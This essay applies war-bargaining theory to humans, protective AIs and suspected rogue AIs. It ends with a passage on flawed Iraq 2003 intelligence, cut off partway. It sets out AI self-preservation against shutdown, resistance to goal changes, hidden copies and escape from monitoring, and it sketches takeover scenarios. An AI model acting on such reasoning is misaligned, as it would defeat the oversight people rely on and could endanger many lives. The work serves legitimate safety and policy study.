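A longer future also strengthens the case for an early strike. If there is a third round with the same odds as the second, the first row of the table changes from favoring peace to favoring fighting. Fighting is then worth 3 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.68, and the best peace is worth 1 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 1.48. If losing to an AI means losing permanently, there are many more rounds than three, and even a moderate shift in power can make an early strike look attractive. The guarantee also has to be larger. For odds of 0.9 and 0.1, it rises from 0.44 of the second prize to 0.58 of each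 later one with three rounds.

### Why an AI's power might jump

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced three kinds of conflict to large, rapid shifts in power: preventive wars, attacks by a side that gains from moving first, and fights over things that affect future power. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such shifts with AI, based on evidence from 2024 or earlier. The first is scaling laws, the finding that a language model's prediction errors fall predictably as developers add data and computing power. The second is emergent capabilities, which appear suddenly once a model passes a certain size. The third is that AI systems may speed up AI development, so that each advance brings the next one sooner.

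Not all of these reasons suggest a sudden shift. Scaling laws describe steady progress, which gives the other side time to adjust. Goldstein accepts, following later work by Fearon, that rational parties may be able to bargain their way through a gradual change, and he considers jumps among the most dangerous cases. Some jumps may come from how a test is scored, since a test that gives no credit for nearly right answers can show a jump when the underlying skill has improved smoothly. But a model that used to fail at the last step of a break-in and can now complete it has suddenly become more dangerous, even if its skill rose gradually.

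In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy explains why the speed of a rival's growth matters as well as the amount. Leaders rarely know how strong a rival will become, so they treat fast growth as a sign that it will overtake them by a wide margin. Fast growth also leaves them less time to find allies, build up their own strength or reach an accommodation, which makes a forceful response more likely. Levy adds that limited shifts in power are most dangerous when they cross a threshold, such as acquiring nuclear weapons. For an AI, the threshold might be the ability to copy itself to servers that nobody else can reach.

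Some deals would themselves shift power. Goldstein's examples are deals over an AI's right to improve itself and over a human-controlled off-switch. Humans who allow some self-improvement weaken their position in the next negotiation, while an AI that accepts an off-switch weakens its own and has to trust humans not to use the switch to extract more concessions. He compares this to a dispute over high ground, where whoever wins the hill can then win the next dispute too.

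### The claim that an attacker needs only one opening

The attacker could also have an advantage in the later fight, because the defensive AI that Barten and Martin describe must obey the law and its attacker need not. They add that the defence fails if an attacker can win in any single domain that is sufficient for takeover, however strong the defence is elsewhere, which they call the "single domain theorem". They guess that attackers have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security, though they call these assessments speculative.

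If there are five such domains and the defenders have a 90% chance of holding each one, independently of the others, they have only about a 59% chance of holding all five. An AI that can choose where to attack may do better still, because it will pick the most weakly defended domain.

But a takeover in one domain usually takes several steps. An AI might have to escape its servers, evade a search, obtain a weapon and then persuade people to give in. If a plan has five steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 59% of the time, and the defenders need to stop only one step. Which calculation fits better depends on whether there is a short, quiet route to takeover. Barten and Martin sketch one. An AI escapes, persuades a human to copy it onto a system connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do so again.

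In another of their scenarios, a fictional system called LogiCore-7 passes its safety tests, hides copies of itself and breaks into industrial control systems. Cybersecurity tools and wider monitoring detect this, and human operators contain the system before it goes further. Because it has already broken into other people's systems, the operators are responding to a breach and don't need a preventive strike.

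The single-domain claim also supports strengthening defenses instead of striking suspects. If one weak domain is enough for a takeover, destroying one suspect leaves that domain just as weak against the next AI. Better screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences, for example, would help against every rogue AI, including those nobody suspects.

### Protective AIs grow too

The two-round model depends on relative strength. Suppose, for illustration, that the humans' chance of winning equals their side's share of the total strength, and that humans and their protective AIs together have nine times the suspect's strength. In the model with *p*₁ = 0.9 and *d* = 0.2, fighting now becomes better than waiting once the humans' later chance of winning drops below 0.55. To reach that point, the suspect has to grow a little more than sevenfold if the human side doesn't grow, and more than seventyfold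 if the human side grows tenfold over the same period.

A protective AI should usually be able to grow faster than a hidden rogue AI, because it can buy chips openly while the rogue has to steal or rent them without attracting attention. But the protective AI's makers need to check that it is still loyal after each upgrade, and a rogue AI may skip such checks when it improves itself, so the protective AI could fall behind for a few crucial months. Levy reports that Britain appeased Germany in the mid-1930s largely because it expected Germany's military gains to be temporary, and the two countries were at war by 1939.

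AI in general can also grow stronger while a particular suspect does not. If a company will replace a model within months, the model itself may be the declining power, because its successors will be stronger and its chance to act is running out. A guard then has good reason to watch the model closely until it is replaced, but no reason to fear that it will grow too strong.

Goldstein's argument also has an internal tension, because he says that AI capabilities are unusually hard to measure, but a preventive motive requires humans to foresee a shift against them. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift and has them estimate it from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause war in its model, but less often than the older models predict. This uncertainty could change the decision in the two-round model. Suppose humans have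 a 90% chance of winning today, which will either fall to 10% or stay the same. Fighting now is better only if the probability of the fall is above about 44%. If it is 30%, waiting is better, and humans may learn more while they wait.

The model also depends on the assumption that a stronger AI will use its strength to reopen the deal. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy argued that the strength of the preventive motive depends partly on the expected probability of a future war, along with the rate of decline and the eventual margin of inferiority. Britain did not attack the United States to stop it from overtaking Britain at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States let the Soviet Union and then China build nuclear weapons. An AI that would keep its agreement does not create a commitment problem, however strong it becomes, but humans may be unable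 to tell it apart from one that would not.

### What an early strike achieves

With *p*₂ = 0.1 and *d* = 0.2, fighting now is better than peace only if humans have at least a 67.5% chance of winning. Goldstein expects humans to be overconfident, so a government that believes its chance is 90% may actually have a chance below 67.5%.

Victory may also be temporary. Levy notes that if the target can rebuild within a few years, the benefits of a strike may not justify the risk. To recover, a state has to rebuild factories and laboratories, but an AI might need only one surviving copy and enough computing power to run it. Suppose that humans win the first fight 90% of the time, but lose the whole second prize if a copy survives. Striking is still better than waiting as long as the chance of missing a copy is below 50%. If the fight destroys 30% of the prize instead of 20%, the limit drops to about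 30%. Missed copies are therefore a more serious objection when the fight would be more destructive, at least when humans expect an enormous shift in power.

An early strike could be very destructive. Goldstein argues that shared boundaries, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, help humans limit their wars, and that these work because each side has something similar to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and the data centres it uses may be inside human cities. Without such limits, the fight could escalate towards total war. Even for the extreme odds of 0.9 and 0.1, an early strike is not worthwhile if it would destroy more than 41% of the prize.

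Strikes that destroy little raise the opposite problem. If suspending an AI destroyed only 2% of the prize, the formula would favour suspension whenever humans expected their chance to fall from 90% to below about 78%. That would include many AIs that are merely improving. The formula gives this result partly because it treats the prize as fixed, when an AI produces some of it. Humans who suspend a useful AI lose its work, and may lose the cooperation of other AIs that see what happened. The formula also ignores harm to the AI itself. An accurate calculation has to include all of these losses in *d*.

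Levy argues that preventive war is less likely when there are several great powers, because a declining state can find allies against the rising one, and a state that weakens itself in a preventive war becomes more vulnerable to the others. If there are many AIs, a protective AI may similarly find others that want to keep the agreement in force, and it would be unwise to use up its computing power and credibility on one suspect while others grow stronger.

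Military planners may nevertheless be drawn to a strike because it looks quick. In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, Lee (2006) examined twelve power shifts between great powers from 1860 to 1945. He argues that war is likely if the declining state has a manoeuvre strategy, which aims for a quick victory, and that the shift will pass peacefully if that state expects a war of attrition. Twelve cases cannot settle the question, but a protective AI that could freeze another system in seconds would offer a quicker strike than any military has had. Its controllers would need to be especially careful about assuming that one strike would end the conflict.

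Psychology may also push people toward striking early. Levy cites evidence that people take more risks when they expect to lose and that leaders take excessive risks to keep their current position. He also quotes Bismarck's remark that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death". Humans who expect AIs to overtake them have the same fear of losing their position, and they would probably write it into a protective AI's instructions.

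### Growth that others can see

The argument so far has treated the AI's growth as something that simply happens. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power between states come from decisions to invest in the military, which an opponent can try to deter. In their model, peace prevails when such investment is perfectly transparent, because the threat of a preventive war is enough to deter it. If a state can hide the investment, it may try to grow stronger before its opponent finds out. The opponent knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that the state has invested.

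In an invented example, secret growth would win an AI an extra 0.5 of the prize, but a guard that detected the growth would take away the 0.2 the AI already has. The AI gains on average from growing unless the chance of detection is above about 71%. Better monitoring can therefore prevent the growth without a strike. Deterrence also requires the guard to leave an AI alone if it does not grow, since an AI that expects a strike either way gains nothing by holding back and may decide to attack first.

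Large data centres are much easier to detect than other kinds of growth because they need land, chips and a great deal of electricity. A better algorithm, or a copy running on thousands of hacked computers, leaves fewer traces, so a protective AI will be most tempted to strike on suspicion when it has little evidence. Monitoring makes both hidden growth and mistaken strikes less likely, so it deserves funding ahead of first-strike weapons.

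It also matters who decides whether the AI grows. When a company trains a more powerful version of its model, the model may have no say in the decision. Threatening the model would then achieve nothing, so the threat has to be aimed at the company. A state can rarely order a rising rival to stop growing, but humans often can stop an AI's growth, at least while they own the chips. Goldstein recommends capping the rate at which capabilities increase, which would directly limit the gap between *p*₁ and *p*₂, and limiting the use of AIs to improve AIs.

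An AI may also behave well only until it has grown strong. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether a rising one is hostile. Limited containment short of war reduces the reward for pretending to be friendly, which makes cooperation better evidence of friendly aims. The declining state learns enough from this evidence to forgo preventive war even when the shift in power is large. In this model, such a war is rational only when the rising side's goals are known to be incompatible. An AI that is only suspected of being rogue does not meet that condition, so the model supports modest limits on its computing power or network access rather than a strike.

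The result may not carry over fully to AIs. A patient AI might accept years of mild restrictions if it expected to escape them eventually, and one that knew how its guards reasoned could send the signals they trusted most. Keeping limits in place after a period of good behaviour gives some protection against this, but it also gives an honest AI less reason to cooperate.

### Making a promise hold

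The case for an early strike is much weaker if somebody can make an AI's promises reliable. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers having the other AIs jointly build a central arbitrator far more capable than any of them. The arbitrator could judge whether an AI intends to keep its commitments, perhaps from its history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour, and would not need to punish anyone. Nobody knows how much more capable it would have to be to do this. Even with the complete wiring diagram of a roundworm with 302 neurons, researchers still cannot fully explain its behaviour.

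The same post suggests that early AIs may be bad at making credible promises because others can't see how they work, while later AIs might redesign themselves so that others can inspect them. If so, the commitment problem could become easier with time, which is a reason to delay a fight, whereas the growth argument is a reason to have it sooner. An AI could still have arranged something in secret before it became transparent.

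A protective AI can enforce a deal without knowing the other AI's intentions or being certain to win a fight. In the earlier case, the humans' chance of winning falls from 90% to 10% and they need 0.44 of the second prize. The other AI would keep 0.56 under the deal but would expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a fight in the second round. If the protective AI can raise the humans' chance in that round to just over 30%, the other AI expects less than 0.56 from a fight and does better by keeping its promise.

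However, humans with a 30% chance of winning would expect only 0.24 from a fight. If the AI broke its promise and offered them 0.3, they would be better off accepting than fighting, and the AI would know this. The guarantee therefore works only if the enforcer responds to a breach even when settling would be better for humans. An automatic system could make that threat believable. Soviet nuclear controls, for example, may have been able to launch on sensor readings alone. But an automatic response to a false alarm would start the fight it was meant to prevent, so the trigger should be a breach that several parties can verify, such as a missed transfer of resources.

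Such a guard also takes resources to maintain. Powell describes a separate reason for war, in which a state compares the cost of deterring an attack indefinitely with the expected cost of eliminating the threat. If guarding against an AI took 5% of each year's resources, four years of guarding would cost as much as a single fight that destroyed 20% of one year's resources. A tired or impoverished government might then prefer to fight. Protective AIs weaken that motive if they can guard with few resources. Several AIs under an agreement could also share the cost of one guard, since each has something to fear from the others.

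## How striking on suspicion can provoke the attack it fears

The argument for an early strike is based on an AI's growing strength and leaves out its ability to predict what its guards will do. If protective AIs strike on suspicion, any AI that might come under suspicion has a reason to escape or attack first, even if it would otherwise have kept its agreement. Goldstein notes this danger in his two-round bargaining model, where a rising power may foresee a preventive attack and strike first.

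### Reciprocal fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether a small chance of attack can grow simply because each side fears what the other fears. His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to.

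Schelling called the compounding a "multiplier" effect. Suppose a guard and an AI each have a 5% chance of attacking for reasons unrelated to fear, such as a software fault, and each percentage point of danger that one side sees in the other adds 0.6 points to its own chance of attacking. The guard's 5% raises the AI's chance to 8%, the AI's 8% raises the guard's to 9.8%, and both settle at 12.5%. If each point of danger adds 0.8 points, they settle at 25%. If it adds a full point, the chance keeps rising until an attack is certain.

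Schelling asked whether this could happen to two rational players who understood their predicament. Nerves alone would not make rational players more dangerous, so something else must raise the danger, and imperfect alarms can do that. In his later book *The strategy of conflict*, he describes how a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a plane and provoke an attack by accident. Spending more on the system can reduce both errors, but for a given budget, reducing one usually increases the other.

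A protective AI that has just missed a real threat will probably lower its threshold for raising an alarm, and it will then strike a larger number of honest AIs. Other AIs that hear of these strikes have more reason to hide copies of themselves. These copies set off more alarms, which are now partly justified. During the Cold War, people could interrupt such a cycle with a telephone call, but two AIs could go through several rounds before anyone could intervene.

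### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, studied a slower version of the burglar and householder's problem, in which a state's efforts to protect itself tend to make other states less secure. They respond by arming themselves, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 article, calls this the "spiral model" and stresses that states seeking only security can fuel the spiral.

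A protective AI could easily start such a spiral. To guard against an escape, it might locate the servers running a suspect's copies and gain the ability to shut them down. A suspect that wanted only to finish its work would see that the protective AI could now erase it without warning, and might save a backup somewhere safe. The backup would look to the protective AI like the first step of an escape.

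Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether one can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Applied to protective AIs, the two conditions give four cases:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive measures look like preparations to attack** | Both sides gain by moving first, and neither can show that it means no harm | Each side alarms the other, but both can still be safe |
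| **Defensive measures look different** | A peaceful side can show its aims, and an aggressive one gives some warning | Both sides can protect themselves without alarming the other |

The table gives humans a reason to prefer some safeguards to others. Better locks on a data centre protect humans without threatening an AI that keeps to its agreement. Remote access to the AI's off-switch also protects humans, but it could be used for an unprovoked strike. Jervis also found cooperation more likely when being exploited does little harm, which is another reason to prefer suspending an AI to deleting it.

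According to *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024), states do worst when attack has an intermediate advantage rather than a very large one. They then need large arsenals to deter one another, and the wars that do break out are long and destructive. War is more likely when attack has a very large advantage, but it is usually shorter and less destructive. By this reasoning, a guard that can freeze a suspect in seconds is safer than one that can damage it without stopping it. But the argument is about how much a war destroys, and humans could lose even a quick war with an AI and never recover.

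### An AI that may be shut down

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) works out when the threat of shutdown would make an AI turn on humans. The AI earns a reward of 1 at each time step while it operates. While it is under human control, humans have a chance *h* of shutting it down permanently at each step. The AI's patience, γ, is the value it puts on a reward one step from now relative to the same reward now. An AI that never resists can expect a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ(1 − *h*)).

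Alternatively, it can confront humans. This costs it *C* once, along with that step's reward. Afterwards nobody can shut it down, and its later rewards are worth γ/(1 − γ). The AI therefore gains from confrontation if *C* is below

*C*∗ = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *h*)).

For a patient AI with γ = 0.99, the threshold rises steeply with the chance of shutdown:

| Chance of shutdown at each step (*h*) | Total reward if the AI stays peaceful | Highest cost at which fighting pays (*C*∗) |
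|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 8 |
| 1% | 50 | 49 |
| 5% | 17 | 82 |

In this model, *h* is the rate at which humans shut down cooperative AIs, whether through false alarms or because a newer AI has replaced them. It does not include shutdowns of AIs that breach their agreements. A guard that often shuts down cooperative AIs by mistake raises *h*, which gives even a peaceful AI more reason to fight.

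Suppose an AI would lose 30 in a confrontation, and does better to fight only if that loss is below a threshold that rises with its chance of being shut down. At a shutdown chance of 0.1%, the threshold is 8, so the AI does better to stay peaceful. If nervous humans then raise the chance to 1%, the threshold passes 30 and the AI does better to fight, although it would have stayed peaceful if they had not acted on their fear. Saklakov similarly notes that an expected attack by humans would raise the AI's incentive to fight, but he leaves this feedback out of his calculations.

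Some AIs are much harder to provoke. One with a patience of 0.5 would not fight even if confrontation carried no penalty and it faced a 50% chance of shutdown at every step, because it cares too little about the future it would preserve by fighting. Saklakov also assumes that an aligned AI incurs an enormous penalty for betraying humans, so it never confronts them whatever the value of *h*. Provocation is a risk with AIs that have long-term goals and keep the peace because it benefits them.

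Saklakov then lets humans choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. He concludes that no peaceful equilibrium exists if the AI would lose nothing, on balance, by confronting them. (An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone.) An AI can meet this condition even when confrontation has a cost, such as a cost of 40 when the threshold is 49. If humans trusted such an AI, it would do at least as well by turning on them, and humans who foresee this will shut it down first.

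Even then, peace is possible but not guaranteed. Saklakov compares the situation to a game with two equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and another in which both attack. An AI that would prefer to cooperate may still fight if it expects to be attacked.

### Three doubtful assumptions

Saklakov's model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes fighting look far better than it would to most AIs. He acknowledges that strong institutions could make confrontation unattractive by lowering the odds of success, but his formula omits this. His game also shows why the lack of a peaceful equilibrium may not mean war. In his table, an AI gets 0 if humans shut it down and a payoff described only as low if both sides attack. If that payoff is below 0, the AI does better by letting itself be shut down.

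He also fixes *h*, so the AI faces the same risk however well it behaves. Under a working agreement, honest conduct should lower the risk. If an AI could cut its chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% by opening its records to inspectors, its threshold for fighting would fall from 49 to 8, giving it a strong reason to open them.

Of these assumptions, the least realistic in cases of suspicion is that each side knows the other's incentives. Humans with that knowledge would never raise a false alarm, because they could see which AIs would gain by turning on them. Saklakov cites computer science results suggesting that checking a complex AI's incentives may be infeasible. Real guards have to act on probabilities, and two guards with the same information may reasonably disagree. His result is therefore better evidence about which incentives are dangerous than about whether humans should strike a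 particular AI.

### Would rights make peace pay?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) traces the problem to the law. It argues that humans and AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. This is harder to resolve than the burglar's situation, because he would leave quietly if the householder convincingly promised not to shoot. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would attack even an opponent it knew to be peaceful, so only a change in the payoffs helps.

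The dilemma arises because the law treats an AI as its developer's property. A company has every reason to replace an AI whose goals overlap 40% with its own if it can get one with 80% overlap. The AI can foresee this, and that the police and perhaps the army would help the company if the AI resisted. Its conflict with the company therefore extends to everyone who might enforce the company's rights. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals, though they consider those models too weak to compete seriously with humans.

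Threats of punishment do little here, because an AI that already expects to be switched off has little more to lose. In Saklakov's terms, *h* is high even if the guards never make a mistake. Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs a right not to be shut down arbitrarily would also fail, since humans cannot credibly promise to honour it once AIs become more dangerous. Such a right also makes AIs better off only by making humans correspondingly worse off, so it may not change the payoffs enough to end the dilemma.

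They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. Humans might promise an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cancer treatment, and a court would enforce the bargain. A contract not to destroy each other would not work, because the destroyed side could not sue. But each small bargain leaves both sides a little better off, and a long series of them can be worth more than a victory that ends trade.

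By the same arithmetic as in Saklakov's model, a protective AI that strikes carelessly would undermine this. Suppose an AI with a patience of 0.99 earns 1 per step from trade. Its future trade is worth about 91 if the chance of a mistaken and permanent strike is 0.1% per step, but only about 17 if the chance is 5%. The rights therefore need protection from the protective AI as well. Someone must also enforce them when a human refuses to pay, which a protective AI that acts only against other AIs would not do.

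Trade does not guarantee peace. Britain and Germany were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Trade would also make AIs richer and therefore stronger, which adds to the fear of their growth that tempts humans to strike. Salib and Goldstein think humans may have something to sell for longer than many expect, because even an AI that is better at everything may gain by leaving some tasks to humans. They accept that a sufficiently powerful AI might need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them. They expect rights to help most with AIs of roughly human power. For those AIs, giving them rights addresses the motive to fight, which monitoring cannot do.

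### When fear keeps the peace

Defenders of a strong protective AI can reply that people who fear the police do not usually attack police stations. A feared enforcer lowers the chance that a rebellion will succeed. Saklakov's model cannot represent this effect, but a small extension can. Suppose an AI gives up nothing beforehand to attempt a takeover, which succeeds with some probability and ends in permanent shutdown if it fails. With a patience of 0.99, success is worth 99. The AI benefits from trying only if 99 times its chance of success exceeds what it expects to gain by staying peaceful.

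| Chance of a mistaken strike at each step | An attempt pays if its chance of success is above, when strikes are permanent | The same, when a mistaken strike is a ten-step suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | No attempt pays |
| 1% | 51% | 92% |
| 5% | 17% | 69% |

Suppose an unguarded AI has a 95% chance of escaping if it tries, and a 0.1% chance at each step that its company will shut it down by mistake. It will try to escape. A protective AI that cuts its chance of escape to 40% deters it, even if the chance of a mistaken shutdown rises to 1% per step, because the AI now needs better than even odds to make an attempt worthwhile. But if the same guard is so quick to strike that the chance of a mistaken shutdown reaches 5% per step, a 40% chance of escape is more than enough, and the AI will try.

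Suspension gives an AI less reason to resist than a permanent strike does. With the same 5% rate of mistakes, an AI that can count on resuming after ten steps needs a 69% chance of success before resisting is worthwhile, so the 40% chance is no longer enough. A guard that cannot avoid false alarms can therefore still avoid provoking much resistance, provided that the suspended AIs really do come back. If the guard quietly deletes some of them, other AIs will treat every suspension as a possible deletion, and the threshold for resisting will fall towards the one for permanent strikes.

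Deterrence works only if an AI believes the guard will leave it alone when it cooperates. A policy of striking on suspicion makes that hard to believe, so a guard that responds forcefully to every proven breach may deter better than one that also strikes on weak suspicion, even though the second uses more force.

A protective AI can wait for better evidence if it would survive a first attack. Schelling argues in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that nuclear forces that can survive an attack help reduce the dangers of false alarms and preemption. Similarly, a protective AI that runs in several places, so that no single attack disables it, has less need to act on an ambiguous signal.

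For a suspected rogue AI, the equivalent of nuclear forces that can survive an attack is a backup of its weights, which an agreement could allow a third party to hold. Unlike those forces, the stored weights cannot be used to hit back. Humans can therefore reduce the AI's fear of deletion without making it more dangerous, an option the superpowers never had with missiles.

The risk of provoking an attack also depends on the suspected AI's power. An AI too weak to resist cannot retaliate, so the danger comes from stronger AIs that are watching how humans treat it. An AI that is sure to win has no reason to fear the protective AI. For AIs in between, the likely reaction is a reason not to strike.

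### Published rules and proof of good conduct

In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a 1960 essay reprinted in *Dædalus*, Schelling (2005) argued that a country can improve its own military position by cooperating with a potential enemy against surprise attack. A protective AI likewise benefits from persuading honest AIs that they are safe, because it then has fewer AIs to fight.

The easiest way to reassure an AI is to publish a list of what triggers each measure. Goldstein revives a proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard to publish "price lists" that match each hostile act with a stated response, such as striking a particular computing cluster for each human city attacked. Szilard and Goldstein meant these lists to limit a war, but a list of smaller penalties could help prevent one. If the listed penalty for an undeclared copy is a one-week freeze, an AI frozen for that reason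 need not assume it will be deleted next.

Published rules do let a rogue AI learn how far it can go. Most police forces deal with this by keeping their surveillance methods secret while the law stays public. A protective AI could likewise announce that it will respond to hidden copies with a freeze, without revealing how it finds them.

An AI can also offer evidence about itself by keeping early-warning duties and passing its actions through a contract gate, as described earlier. It will find it much harder to prove that it has no hidden copy. Patell and Guest (2026) face the same problem between states in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they are not tempted into preventive war. Verification would have to cover the AI systems that rivals know of and show that no secret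 ones exist.

Patell and Guest examine several ways to make a promise believable. Spending money to show good faith does not work well, because an aggressive state will spend the same amount to avoid a preventive war and then break its word. Penalties for breaking a promise work better, but only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain. If domination is worth 100 and the penalty is 30, an aggressive state will make the promise, wait until it is strong enough, then break it and accept the penalty. If the penalty is above 100, even an aggressive state keeps its promise, and rivals are safe without finding out which kind of state they face.

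This is useful for AIs because their aims are hard to read. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place its AI chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. An AI could hold its computing power on the same terms. It would lose the chips if it broke its agreement, and the guards would not need to know what it privately wanted. Humans could also deposit resources that would go to the AI's chosen projects if a protective AI deleted it without a proven breach. The deposit would reassure only an AI that cared about something beyond its own survival.

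Two difficulties in their paper are at least as serious for AIs. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to an actor that later grows much stronger. Intentions also change, as when a government loses an election. Developers retrain and replace AIs, so a promise by this year's model may be weak evidence of what next year's will do. An AI might likewise doubt a promise by its guards, who could receive new instructions overnight.

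The most ambitious option is to make an unprovoked strike physically difficult. Patell and Guest describe "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. A protective AI might similarly be free to freeze a suspect at any time, but have a lock that prevents it from deleting one without evidence of a breach. The lock would have to resist deception by the AI's own controllers, who might fake a breach to open it, and by a rogue AI, which might hide a real breach to keep it shut. Patell and Guest expect simple conditions to be easier to enforce than a general ban on striking first, since a system can check its own location more reliably than it can judge who started a fight. For example, a simple rule could bar the protective AI from deleting anything outside certain data centres, though this would reassure only the AIs that run elsewhere.

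They consider their strongest mechanisms speculative and doubt that the United States would accept them today. They are more hopeful when rivals are unsure of American intentions, because modest measures may then reduce the fear enough to prevent a war. Similarly, an AI that is unsure of its guards' intentions does not need to be certain that they will never strike by mistake. In the earlier table, an AI with a 40% chance of escape is deterred once it believes the chance of a mistaken permanent strike is below about 1.5% per step.

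## Iraq in 2003 and the record of preventive force

Whoever strikes on suspicion has to judge another party's intentions from incomplete evidence. Investigators have examined the American and British case for invading Iraq in March 2003 more closely than any other such judgement. The two governments said that Saddam Hussein had kept chemical and biological weapons in defiance of the United Nations and was trying to build a nuclear weapon. Iraq was not about to attack either country, so the invasion was preventive, although both governments also defended it as enforcement of the disarmament terms Iraq had accepted in 1991.

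After the invasion, a large search team could go almost anywhere in Iraq, so the inquiries could compare the original suspicion with fairly complete findings. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* gives the fullest account of how the analysis went wrong. President Bush appointed the commission, and Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb chaired it. In Britain, Lord Butler reviewed the intelligence in 2004, and Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry reported in 2016.

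### What the agencies believed

In September 2002, with a vote on war approaching, senators asked American intelligence agencies for a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative joint judgement. The agencies finished it in about three weeks instead of the usual several months. According to the National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), Iraq had biological weapons, had probably stocked between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The agencies had high confidence in the biological claim and moderate confidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

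The agencies were much less sure what Saddam would do. The estimate assigns low confidence to its judgements about when he would use such weapons, whether he would attack American territory and whether he would share weapons with al-Qaeda. The agencies thought he was avoiding attacks on the United States for the time being because he feared giving Washington a stronger reason for war. They expected him to attempt such attacks if he believed that an assault on his regime was unavoidable, so by their assessment the invasion was the event most likely to provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent.

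UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after an absence of four years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which handled the nuclear inspections, found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led the chemical, biological and missile inspections, complained at first that Iraq had not really accepted disarmament and later reported better cooperation. On 7 March 2003 he told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months, and the invasion began less than two weeks later.

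The search team found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant chemical stockpile and no biological one. The agencies were right about little except Iraq's missiles, some of which exceeded the UN's range limit. A senior official later defended the estimate in a statement that ProCon reprints, arguing that the agencies had been on solid ground in reaching their judgements. The commission accepts part of that defence, noting that other countries' services made the same mistake and that suspicion was reasonable given Saddam's record. But it found that the agencies should have been "less wrong" and much more open about how little they knew.

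### An assumption that hardened

The overestimate of Iraq's weapons began with an earlier underestimate. In November 1990 American analysts judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered a much larger nuclear programme than anyone had suspected, and in 1995 they learned that they had underestimated the biological programme too. They resolved not to underestimate Iraq again. By 2002 their reasonable guess that Iraq was still hiding weapons had become a presumption, and they were in effect demanding proof that it had disarmed.

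They built further judgements on the presumption. They based the figure of up to 500 tonnes of chemical agents largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts and its capacity to produce such agents. They based the claim that Iraq had added much of the stock in the previous year on satellite pictures of lorries at ammunition depots. That claim depended on the lorries carrying chemical weapons, but a review after the war concluded that they were probably doing ordinary military maintenance and supply work. Some of the chemical weapons analysts had been coming to think that Iraq did not have much of a programme, until reports of mobile biological laboratories changed their minds. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding one kind of weapon, it was probably hiding the other.

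The commission calls this "layering", meaning that each new assessment adopted the conclusion of the one before without its uncertainty. Suppose a conclusion needs three premises, each 80% likely given the ones before it. The conclusion is then only about 51% likely, but a reader who sees "probably" three times may well take it for 80%. The analysis also relied heavily on information from before the inspectors left in late 1998, according to a CIA review.

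The United States also more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and it began to photograph some depots regularly for the first time. Nobody made sure that the analysts understood this. They saw more activity in the pictures and concluded that Iraq was doing more, but much of the apparent increase may have come from taking more pictures.

### The aluminium tubes

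Centrifuges can enrich uranium for a bomb by spinning it at very high speed in cylindrical rotors. In 2001, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres across, and obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way to Iraq. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which has the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were for rockets.

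Iraq already made an 81-millimetre rocket, which it had declared to inspectors in 1996. The rocket's tubes matched the new ones in alloy, diameter and wall thickness. The US Army's rocket specialists nevertheless judged it highly unlikely that the new tubes were for rockets, and their two main analysts later admitted that they had not known the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges.

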